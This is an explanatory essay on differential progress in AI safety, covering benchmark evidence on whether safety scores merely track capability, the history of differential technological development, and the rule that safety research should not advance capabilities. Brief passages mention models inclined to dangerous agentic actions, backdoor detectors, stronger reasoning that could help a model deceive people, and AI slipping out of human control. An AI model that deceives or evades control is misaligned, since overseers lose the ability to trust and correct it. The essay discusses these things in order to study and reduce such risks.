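# Differential progress in AI safety research: improving safety without advancing capabilities

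## What it means to separate safety from capability

Differential progress in AI safety means making AI systems safer than they would have become through gains in capability alone. Researchers who pursue it worry that work meant to improve safety can also make systems more powerful, and that more powerful systems bring new risks. The idea is part of a broader proposal called differential technological development, which is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protection arrives first. Applying it to AI requires distinguishing safety from capability, which is hard even in simple cases.

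A developer who trains a larger model may see its score on a safety test go up. Meta's Llama 3.1 language models come in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested these and 20 other models on writing plans for robots. Suppose a robot is told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table and shutting it in a drawer both reach the goal, but only the drawer keeps it from the child. The prompt mentions the child but does not say which actions are dangerous. On 1,044 hard tasks of this sort, the share of plans that both worked and avoided danger rose from 1.1% for the smallest Llama 3.1 model to 21.6% for the largest.

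The nearly twentyfold gain may not reflect safety alone, because a plan that fails to reach the goal scores zero on this measure even if it is harmless. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored reaching the goal and avoiding danger separately. To measure danger avoidance alone, their checking program stepped through each plan as though every action were possible and recorded whether any action triggered a danger.

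| Llama 3.1 model | Plan works | Plan avoids danger, workable or not | Plan works and is safe | Plan works and is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.9% | 45.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| 70 billion | 21.7% | 55.7% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| 405 billion | 52.5% | 52.0% | 21.6% | 30.9% |

The largest model writes workable plans about thirteen times as often as the smallest. It avoids danger only slightly more often than the smallest, and less often than the middle one. Nearly all of the gain in the "safe" column therefore comes from better planning. The share of workable plans that are safe also rises, from 29.3% for the smallest model to 41.2% for the largest, but the first figure is based on only about 12 safe plans out of 41 workable ones, and the share hardly changes between the two larger models.

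The last column, the difference between the first and the third, shows how often a robot that carried out every workable plan would do something dangerous. The rate is about 3% of tasks with the smallest model and 31% with the largest, so the number of usable dangerous plans rose along with the safety score. It is unclear whether the developer made the robot safer, because it finishes more jobs without hurting anyone but also finishes more jobs in ways that could hurt someone.

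Danger avoidance can improve by other means. Three commercial models, including GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, avoided danger on 71% to 81% of tasks, while the 18 open models avoided it on 38% to 57%, regardless of size. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also commercial, wrote workable plans for 93% of tasks but avoided danger on only half. The gap probably comes from how companies trained the three leading models, but the companies disclose too little for Zhang and colleagues to identify the cause.

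Few safety results separate gains in safety from gains in capability. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, found higher safety scores for larger models in all five model series it examined, and described this as consistent with earlier reports that safety alignment improves with scale. That may be right, but the scores could also be higher because larger models know more medicine.

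### Benchmarks, compute, base models and chat models

Both of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. A safety metric is a score meant to measure some property that makes a model less dangerous, and by convention a higher score means a safer model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of how safety scores correlate with capability, points out that benchmarks inform people about models but also give developers something to compete over. If a developer can climb a safety leaderboard just by building a bigger model, it can earn credit for safety by doing what it already planned to do.

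"Bigger" usually means more parameters, more training text and more computation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Many developers do not publish it, so researchers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words and word fragments), then multiplying by six. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

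Most of that computation goes into the base model, which learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. A base model can continue a document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse harmful requests. Developers turn it into a chat model by further training it on example conversations and on people's judgements of which reply is better. Much of the deliberate safety work happens at this stage. For the models in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe behaviour, and safe replies for the model to imitate. They also picked the safest of several replies to further prompts. Meta trained a scoring model on these choices, then trained the chat model to produce replies that scored well.

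Two chat models may differ both in scale and in how much safety training they received, so a difference between their safety scores could come from either. Comparing base models removes most of that ambiguity, and *Llama 2* includes scores on two safety benchmarks for four base models before any safety tuning. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and the score is the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative. ToxiGen measures the percentage of output that is toxic, but the table below shows the percentage that was not toxic, so that a higher score is safer on both benchmarks.

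| Llama 2 base model | Truthful and informative | Not toxic | Rank by size | Rank by truthfulness | Rank by non-toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.29% | 78.75% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 13 billion | 41.86% | 73.90% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 34 billion | 43.45% | 78.81% | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 70 billion | 50.18% | 75.40% | 4 | 4 | 2 |

### Rank correlation, worked by hand

A rank correlation measures how far two orderings of the same items agree. The usual version, Spearman's, runs from 1 for identical orderings, through 0 for no overall tendency either way, to −1 for exactly reversed ones. When there are no ties, the calculation is short. Take the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, square it, add up the squares, and put the sum into

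ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models. With four models the denominator is 4 × 15 = 60.

For size and truthfulness, every difference is zero, so ρ = 1. For size and non-toxicity, the differences are −2, 1, −1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/60 = 0. With no safety tuning, the four models' scores rose 17 points with size on one safety metric, truthfulness, and showed no trend on the other, non-toxicity.

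Because the formula uses only ranks, it can compare benchmarks with quite different scales, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. Going from 13 to 34 billion parameters added 1.6 points of truthfulness and going from 34 to 70 billion added 6.7, yet each counts as one rank. Four models are also far too few for a firm conclusion. The 7 and 34 billion parameter models differ by 0.06 points on toxicity, and if they swapped ranks, the correlation would drop from 0 to −0.4. Even the perfect correlation of 1 has a 1 in 24 chance of arising from a random ordering. Serious studies therefore use dozens of models.

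### General capabilities and their mixed effect on safety

That example used size as a stand-in for capability, but capability is what a model can do, however many parameters it has. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses "general capabilities" for things such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. The word "typical" matters because no system does well on every task that mathematics can define, and a system can have general capabilities without doing so.

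It makes sense to speak of general capabilities, in this sense, because models that are good at one ordinary task are rarely bad at another. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) from a July 2026 leaderboard on twelve benchmarks, which ranged from academic knowledge to paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and a single combined score captured 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75%, for ten benchmarks and 156 models. Both analyses use data from the same evaluation company, Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

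Summarizing capability in one number loses some information. Zhu could predict a model's result on a left-out benchmark slightly better from three underlying factors than from one, though only with linear prediction methods; with methods based on decision trees, one factor worked better. Release date also accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Because newer models are better at most things, it is harder to tell whether capability or something else that changed over the same years made them safer.

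*PropensityBench* (2025) suggests that safety does not simply rise with general ability, which is a reason to research it separately. It tests whether models acting as agents tend towards dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, and it found a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top of the ability ratings and among the models most inclined to dangerous behaviour, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less inclined to it.

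Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that greater capability can make an AI system safer in some respects. An agent with a better picture of the world can foresee side effects, and one that plans further ahead can avoid steps it cannot undo. But they argue that the same abilities serve bad ends equally well. A malicious user gets a better tool, and a system that has slipped out of human control becomes harder to stop. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a web page that accompanies a textbook on AI safety, gives the example of a language model whose stronger reasoning helps it avoid harmful answers and might also help it deceive people. Hendrycks and Mazeika make the general case with an old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. A person can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind, and they see no reason to expect a machine to be different. They therefore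 treat a capabilities externality, a rise in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research, as having an uncertain effect on safety overall.

### Four areas of safety research

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides research that aims more directly at safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, often known as the four pillars.

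Robustness researchers try to build models that withstand attackers and rare, extreme events. One proposal is to test systems in simulations full of unusual situations, such as a self-driving car encountering a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down.

Monitoring research gives a model's operators ways to spot misuse, unreliable predictions and functions nobody knew the model had. Researchers might build detectors for backdoors, such as a hidden flaw that makes a face-recognition lock open for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery.

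Alignment research aims to build models that represent human values, including ones that are hard to express in a formula, and pursue them safely. One example is work on agents that prefer actions they can easily reverse.

Systemic safety research uses machine learning to reduce dangers in the environment where AI systems operate. Models that find and repair insecure code are one example, since an attacker who breaks into ordinary software may gain control of the AI system that runs on it.

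Hendrycks and Mazeika later related the four areas to a formula from hazard analysis, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, in which the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. Robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment makes the model less of a hazard. Systemic safety can affect all three factors.

The 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues concentrated on problems that greater capability should make worse, or that seemed likely to become harder within the decade for some other reason. Under that rule, a fault that the next, larger model will probably lack gets low priority, however serious it is today. The rule depends on forecasts, which can be wrong. The same paper noted that language models produced more misconceptions as they became larger. Two years later, the Llama 2 base models showed the opposite trend on TruthfulQA, although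 their score also required answers to be informative, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

### Kinds of evidence

We can use arguments to explain why a capability might raise one risk and lower another, and why it matters which technology comes first. But arguments are a poor guide to how large these effects are, and the misconceptions example suggests that they can mislead us even about the direction of a trend.

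Correlations across many models show whether a safety benchmark ranks models in much the same order as ordinary capability tests. If it does, a better score is weak evidence of separate progress on safety. But these correlations describe only the models that developers have built, and newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. A high correlation therefore cannot by itself establish that capability produced the safety score, and it is little help in predicting what a particular safety method would do.

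To measure how a method affects safety and capability, researchers need experiments that compare one model before and after applying the method, on both safety metrics and ordinary tasks. Such an experiment can isolate the method's effect, including any loss of capability, but only for that model and those tests. It also cannot show what other people will later do with the method. Researchers can learn about later uses from case reports, which trace how a method that began as safety research ended up in more capable products. A single good case is enough to prove that this happens, but not how often.

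The remaining evidence consists of estimates of how much past safety research sped up AI as a whole. These estimates address the original worry most directly, but they are the least certain because each depends on a judgement about how fast the field would have moved without that research.

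## The argument for changing the order in which technologies arrive

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) coined the term "differential technological development" in a survey of threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its future. AI was on his list, but his main example was nanotechnology. He imagined robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves and feed on organic matter, so that one malicious person could destroy the biosphere by releasing them. Such robots looked considerably easier to build than a defence against them, so he expected a "period of vulnerability" after the weapon existed but before a defence was ready. A ban would be hard to enforce because the work would need no rare materials or large factories, and a single breach could be fatal. Bostrom therefore proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that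 make other technologies less dangerous.

Nobody has built such robots, but the reasoning applies to other technologies, and Bostrom restated it as a general principle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had already extended the idea from technologies to knowledge in 2012, which they called differential intellectual progress. For AI, this meant that work on the scientific and philosophical problems of making AI safe should stay ahead of work on making it more capable. The extension is useful because much safety research produces a proof, a test or a training method rather than a product.

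Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the idea into innovation policy. They contrast technologies that increase risk with three kinds that reduce it: safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does for a fossil fuel power plant. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus, limits the harm without changing the risky technology. A substitute, such as solar power, provides the same benefit with less risk.

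In a later book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, one of the co-authors, also gives an example of a safeguard that came late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented the locks, took years to adopt them properly, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

### The premises and a worked example

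The argument has four premises:

1. People will probably build dangerous technologies sooner or later, even if others try to stop them.
2. Deliberate effort can change the order in which technologies arrive.
3. The order affects the total risk.
4. People can tell, early enough to act, which technologies raise risk and which lower it.

If all four premises hold, anyone who wants to reduce risk has a reason to speed up safeguards relative to hazards. Bostrom says little about the fourth, but Sandbrink and colleagues make it an explicit condition.

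The third premise is the easiest to check because it is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a hazard will arrive in year 10 and its safeguard in year 13, leaving people exposed for three years, and each year of exposure carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The table shows what happens if a research project brings one or both dates forward.

| Effect of the project | Hazard arrives | Safeguard arrives | Exposed period | Chance of catastrophe while exposed |
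|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | Year 10 | Year 13 | 3 years | 5.9% |
| Safeguard 2 years sooner, hazard 1 year sooner | Year 9 | Year 11 | 2 years | 4.0% |
| Both 2 years sooner | Year 8 | Year 11 | 3 years | 5.9% |
| Safeguard 1 year sooner, hazard 2 years sooner | Year 8 | Year 12 | 4 years | 7.8% |

If a project brings the safeguard forward by *s* years and the hazard by *h* years, the exposed period shrinks by *s* − *h* years, to a minimum of zero. A project can therefore speed up the hazard and still reduce the risk if it speeds up the safeguard more. On this measure, delaying the hazard by a year does as much good as getting the safeguard a year sooner.

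Bostrom reached a similar view of the case in which both dates move equally. He considered a development neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally. He made an exception for developments in countries "we identify as responsible", because those countries would gain a larger lead over their enemies. This exception depends on identifying the responsible countries correctly, and rival countries will not agree on which ones they are.

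In the example, the safeguard is perfect. If it left a risk of 0.2% a year, the next 30 years would add about 5.8%, nearly as much as the three unprotected years, and a better safeguard might then reduce the risk more than an earlier one. The example also leaves out other uses of the time before the hazard arrives. If the hazard and the safeguard both arrive two years earlier, the exposed period stays the same length, but governments have two fewer years to prepare for it.

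In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) count this lost time as a disadvantage. They write for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. Some AI applications might help with large risks but also speed up AI in general. For these, they would weigh the benefit of having the application sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later. They expect the answer to change over time and to depend on how harmful one thinks faster AI progress is.

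### Whether bans could do better

If people could reliably prevent dangerous technologies, they would have less reason to care about the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent any feasible technology with large commercial potential. Sandberg discusses Bostrom's stronger claim, the technology completion conjecture: unless research and development more or less stop, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide.

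Sandberg's review of past bans gives the conjecture partial support. In the 1990s the US government failed to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, because code crosses borders easily. Decades of drug prohibition suppressed research on the drugs more than their production and use. International controls on nuclear weapons have worked better, since a bomb requires materials and industrial plants that are hard to obtain or hide. Bans on human cloning and on lasers designed to blind soldiers have largely held, but few people wanted either. Sandberg finds that bans tend to succeed where the equipment is large, expensive and visible, where demand is low, or where a single authority makes the decision, though none of the bans he reviewed was completely effective.

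The number of people able to build a technology matters too. Sandberg relies here on the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one actor can bring about an outcome for everybody. Suppose building something would be a mistake, and each of 20 well-meaning laboratories has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real laboratories talk to and watch one another, so their errors are not independent and the true figure could be quite different, but the chance generally grows with the number of laboratories.

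In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly. He compares them to a front-door lock, which is useful even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He also suggests that public opposition to nuclear power made some nuclear technologies so expensive to pursue that developers dropped or postponed them, even though they might have sold well. His other example is ASML, which has a near monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. The United States has pressed ASML to restrict its sales to China, and Nielsen guesses that a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up.

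Nielsen is right about this, but his point weakens the argument less than it seems to. Delay is half of Bostrom's definition. In the worked example, a ban that held for only three years would still remove the exposed period, because the safeguard would arrive in the same year as the hazard. The first premise can therefore be weaker than the completion conjecture. It only needs to be that nobody should count on a ban lasting forever.

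AI meets only some of Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban. Training the largest models requires expensive computing facilities that are hard to hide, but demand for AI is enormous and no single authority controls its development.

### Whether anyone can change the order

Some technologies depend on earlier ones, so their order is fixed. A telescope, for example, requires clear glass. Many others developed independently of one another, and Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If inoculation had come first, it could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. The example shows that a different order was possible, but not that anyone at the time could have known to aim for it.

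Deliberate acceleration has a better record than that might suggest. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their technology forward by a decade or more, although both came out of a contest between great powers and consumed a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more useful precedent. Its supporters developed it as a substitute for fossil fuels, first because they feared these would run out and later because of pollution and climate change. Their early push had lasting effects because each round of sales made the next one cheaper. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings bring it down to about 11% of where it started.

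People seldom pursue safeguards that persistently, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider several reasons why a smaller effort might achieve nothing. If an application is valuable, companies may build it soon anyway. Automated research may later let anyone reproduce the work easily. New methods may also make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. They reply that a brief head start can still matter if it comes at a critical time. In the worked example, one year is a third of the exposed period. They also advise choosing work that companies have little reason to do.

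Nielsen suggests where such work is likely to be found. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year. The Comet's reputation never recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. The market rewarded safety because the danger was obvious and fell on the customers. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread over people who never bought the product. Safeguards against such harms are the most likely to arrive late and to benefit from extra effort.

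Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would rather speed up safeguards than slow down hazards, because slowing a technology antagonizes the people who want it, and if one investor withdraws, another can step in. Speeding one up requires no general agreement. Sandberg makes the same point by reversing the unilateralist's curse: if five funders each have an independent 30% chance of backing a good safeguard, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. But the same calculation applies to a bad project that a funder mistakes for a safeguard, so the freedom to act alone is an advantage only if funders can tell the two apart.

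### Whether anyone can tell hazards from safeguards

Collingridge (1980) gave the classic reason for doubting that people can steer technology in *The social control of technology*. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is often too embedded in the economy to control easily. Differential technological development requires people to act early, when they know least about those effects.

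Even people whose job is to spot military uses can miss them. In the 1960s the Soviet researcher Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

The Soviet censors failed at what may have been an unusually hard case, and Sandberg thinks prediction is easier in some circumstances. Physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Forecasters can extrapolate when a technology improves in small, regular steps. When a technology spreads slowly, as cars did, engineers can watch what goes wrong and design protections. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law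 review article, partly supports this view, reporting that risk management has tended to work better where people understand how the harm comes about, even if the technology is new.

The October 2022 version of *Differential technology development* argued that the approach may still be useful after a harmful technology has spread widely. Low-emission energy is an example, since fossil fuels were widely used before solar panels became cheap.

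Dual use, meaning that the same technology can be used for both protection and attack, is a more serious problem because better forecasts do not remove it. Nielsen's clearest example is the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States, which sounds purely defensive. Many analysts argued that it would make nuclear war more likely, because a country that no longer fears retaliation can more easily strike first. Vaccines are usually more clearly defensive, though an attacker that had vaccinated its own side could release a disease more freely. Nielsen has found that well-informed people often say it is obvious how to classify a technology, but disagree about the answer.

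In the founding paper, published in 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies most worth hastening. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would shorten the wait for a defence against nanotechnology. Nielsen answers that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped weapon builders more than defence builders. He suspects that few people today would count work on it as differential technological development, and wonders whether people apply the label according to whichever danger they are discussing most. Bostrom also listed surveillance as a way to reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

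Researchers also do not control what others learn from their work. Bostrom describes an Australian team that was trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice but accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The team soon published the result. He mentions a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier. In the worked example, this kind of spread would make *h* larger. This does not refute the argument, but *h* is often harder to estimate than *s* because it depends on what strangers will do with a published result. Machine learning researchers have the same difficulty with methods that could make a model both safer and more capable, and some have adopted a rule against advancing capabilities during safety work.

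Defenders of the idea have conceded some of its limits. Sandberg says it works least well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. AI is one of these, so the principle is of little use for deciding whether AI as a whole is a hazard or a safeguard. It is more likely to help with particular methods and applications. Sandbrink and colleagues came to describe their approach as one lens among several, which can suggest policies but cannot replace a broader review of them. The journal version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the old name. Nielsen remains unsure whether the category is defined well enough to be useful, and recommends that people with different backgrounds regularly reassess any work given that label.

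### How people now apply the idea to AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, popularised a version of the idea in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc" (others write "def/acc"), which stands for defensive acceleration, among other things. Buterin wants people to build technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. He also prefers tools that work without a powerful central authority, because he fears such an authority could itself become a danger. Bostrom's 2002 paper, by contrast, supported surveillance and, as a last resort, military force against countries that refused to regulate dangerous nanotechnology.

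Defensive acceleration avoids some of the political difficulties of bans, but it still has the problem of dual use. Cleaner air is hard to turn against anyone, but a program that finds flaws so that the software's owner can repair them may be equally useful to an intruder.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the idea to specific AI applications. Some, such as forecasting systems and reliable fact-checkers, would help people anticipate events. Others would help rival companies or countries reach agreements and verify that everyone keeps them. A third group would address particular dangers directly, for example by automating research on AI alignment or screening orders for dangerous viruses. Supporters could build specialised datasets, persuade AI companies to reserve computing power for these uses, or remove obstacles such as poor user interfaces. Forethought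 does not expect to bring most applications forward by many years, but argues that when AI is improving quickly, even a few months could be enough for a protective capability to arrive before a dangerous one.

Some of these projects would speed up AI in general more than others. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt consider negotiation tools peripheral to AI progress and expect that building them would speed it up very little. Automated research is riskier in this respect, since a system that can do research in one field may help automate it in another. But a small group might use the better coordination that negotiation tools provide to take and keep power over everyone else.

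Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also discuss favouring safer ways of building AI, which they call differential paradigm development. For instance, developers could build an agent from a language model and ordinary software, so that people can read much of what passes between the parts, instead of training the whole agent as one opaque system. Early choices like this can last because later developers build on what already exists. But competing with the richest companies over basic methods would be expensive, and success might speed up AI as a whole more than any single application would.

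Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies the idea to treaties. Many proposals for an international AI project would give it a monopoly on the most advanced AI development. Forethought's proposal would limit the monopoly to training runs that both exceed a set amount of computation and aim at especially dangerous abilities, chiefly the ability to automate AI research or chip design. The concern is that using AI to improve AI could lead to extremely fast progress and leave people little time to respond. Companies could continue to develop other advanced systems, and governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage helpful ones, including AI for forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides.

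Companies would probably accept this more readily than a general ban, and countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they shared the benefits. But the boundary is hard to draw because AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. A rule against automating AI research would therefore have to restrict things that general-purpose models do every day. Forethought also acknowledges in its note that outsiders might retrain a permitted model until it gained a prohibited ability, in which case the safeguard would have made the hazard arrive sooner too.

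## The rule that safety research should not advance capabilities

Differential technological development is advice about whole technologies, but a machine learning researcher usually faces smaller decisions, such as whether a new training method is worth pursuing as safety work. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika turned the general argument into a rule for these decisions: anyone who claims to have made AI safer should show that the work did not simply make it more capable. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside defended the same rule in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts from 2022. Some people in the field had argued that hardly any safety problems can be studied without also advancing capabilities. In response, Hendrycks and Woodside judged how well research in each of a dozen areas could follow the rule.

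### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the rule with a diagram that plots general capabilities against a safety metric. A researcher tries to make model A safer. One method produces model B, which scores higher on safety and the same on capabilities. Another produces model C, which scores higher on both. The safety metric alone would show progress in both cases, but they consider only B a clear improvement, because C's extra capability is an externality that makes its overall effect uncertain. They do not call capability bad in itself, and they expect humanity to need more of it eventually.

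Model C is a common outcome. For example, pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, improves accuracy as well as several measures of robustness and monitoring.

Safety work can also raise capability. Some researchers train language models on people's preferences between summaries, answers or computer programs, and describe this as teaching the model human values. But people tend to prefer the output of a smarter model, so the training can make the model more capable in general. Work on truthfulness can do the same. A model may make more true statements because it knows more (accuracy), because its stated confidence better matches how often it is right (calibration), or because it more often reports what it internally represents as true (honesty). Hendrycks and Mazeika class accuracy as an ordinary capability and recommend that safety researchers work on calibration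 and honesty.

In both cases, they propose narrowing the goal to exclude anything that ordinary AI research already pursues. For example, they suggest modelling lasting human values such as friendship and knowledge instead of preferences about summaries.

### Three versions of the rule

Hendrycks and Mazeika word the rule in three ways within a single paragraph, as if each followed from the one before. They are in fact different tests:

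1. **Net risk must fall.** Researchers should show that their work reduces total risk, after counting any harm from added capability.
2. **Safety must rise above the default trend.** Researchers should improve the balance between safety and capabilities, so that models become safer than they would have become anyway.
3. **Capability must not rise.** Researchers should try to avoid capabilities externalities altogether.

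A made-up example shows how they differ. Suppose that, among existing models, each extra point of general capability comes with 0.5 extra points of safety. Researchers apply three methods, P, Q and R, to the same model. Each method's gain above trend is its safety gain minus half its capability gain.

| Method | Safety gain | Capability gain | Safety gain the trend predicts | Gain above trend | Passes version 2? | Passes version 3? |
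|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Q | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 | No | No |
| R | 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 | Yes | No |

Method P produces something like model B in the diagram, and Q produces something like model C. No model in the diagram corresponds to R, which raises capability a little and safety a lot. R is the best of the three methods under version 2, but it fails version 3.

Version 1 also requires a number for the harm that each point of capability causes but the safety metric doesn't measure, such as the harm from giving criminals a better tool. Suppose each point of safety removes one unit of risk and each point of capability adds *k* units. The change in risk is then *k* times the capability gain, minus the safety gain.

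| Method | Change in risk if *k* = 0.2 | If *k* = 1 | If *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Q | −3.6 | +6 | +30 |
| R | −9.2 | −6 | +2 |

If capability does little harm, all three methods reduce risk and R reduces it most, but if capability does a lot of harm, only P reduces risk. Nobody knows the value of *k*, which could even be negative, since capability may do more good than harm. Version 1 is the most important test, but no experiment on a single model can settle it.

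That uncertainty is the best reason for version 3. Method P reduces risk by the same amount whatever *k* is, so a researcher can choose it without first settling how dangerous AI progress is. But the researcher must then turn down R, which would reduce risk more than P whenever *k* is below 1.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend avoiding capabilities externalities for a different reason, which is that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. This supports version 2, which R easily satisfies, but not version 3. The arithmetic of arrival times doesn't support version 3 either, since a project that speeds up a hazard can still reduce risk overall.

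Version 2 also has a weakness, because subtracting 0.5 for each point of capability gives the same answer as version 1 with *k* set to 0.5, and there is no reason for *k* to equal the trend. The trend describes how safety scores rise with capability among existing models, while *k* describes harm that the safety scores leave out. A method can therefore beat the trend and still increase risk, as R does when *k* is 3, or only match the trend and still reduce risk, as Q does when *k* is 0.2.

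The result also depends on estimating the trend correctly. Q would be 1.2 points above the trend if the true slope were 0.4, and 1.2 points below if it were 0.6. R would remain about 8 points above in either case. Version 2 is therefore more reliable for methods with large effects than for the many close to the trend.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of AI agents, uses reasoning similar to version 2. It reports that fine-tuning for safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains alone would predict, and presents this as grounds for cautious optimism. Applying version 3 would also require knowing whether the fine-tuning made the agents better at ordinary tasks.

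### Problems with a safety-capabilities ratio

Hendrycks and Mazeika also describe the aim of version 2 as improving "a safety-capabilities ratio". Their qualifier, "so to speak", is sensible because an actual ratio gives strange results.

The ratio of safety gain to capability gain is 0.5 for Q and 2.5 for R, but it is undefined for P because P's capability gain is zero. A method that added 0.1 points of safety and almost no capability would also have a much higher ratio than R.

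Dividing the model's total safety score by its total capability score avoids this, but the result then depends on where the model started.

| Model | Starting at 50 safety, 50 capability | Starting at 20 safety, 80 capability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any method | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| After P | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| After Q | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| After R | 1.11 | 0.36 |

P ranks slightly above R from the first starting point and below it from the second. Q makes the ratio worse in one case and better in the other, although its effect on the model is the same in both. Benchmark designers set the zero point of their scales more or less arbitrarily, so these reversals are meaningless. The gain above trend avoids this problem because it uses only differences between scores.

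Both measures can reward a method for damaging a model. A method that added one point of safety and removed 20 points of capability would be 11 points above the trend in the example, but few developers would adopt it. Hendrycks and Mazeika separately ask researchers whether their approach trades off strongly against capability or economic value. If it does, they expect competitive pressure to keep it out of use unless regulation requires it.

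### What researchers should measure and ask

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers test the balance between safety and capabilities by taking two measurements for each paper. The first is how much the method improves its safety metric, such as a classifier's accuracy on images deliberately altered to fool it. The second is how the method changes scores that track general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, or the points an agent earns in Atari video games. Researchers can then see whether they improved safety by more than the change in capability would predict, and more cautious researchers can check whether capability stayed roughly constant. One example is anomaly detection, the task of spotting unusual inputs, where some methods improve detection without much effect on accuracy.

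The second measurement is harder than it looks because Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a method "can be used" to increase general capabilities, not just whether it did so in one experiment. A technique may leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged and still give another laboratory an idea for a better model.

A questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika call an x-risk sheet covers some of the gap. Six of its questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities:

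- How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities?
- How might it speed up general capabilities or bring catastrophic risks forward?
- Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already work on?
- Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, planning, reasoning, helpfulness or following clear instructions?
- In people, does general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predict the skill in question?
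- Does the work improve safety along with, or as a result of, advances in other capabilities?

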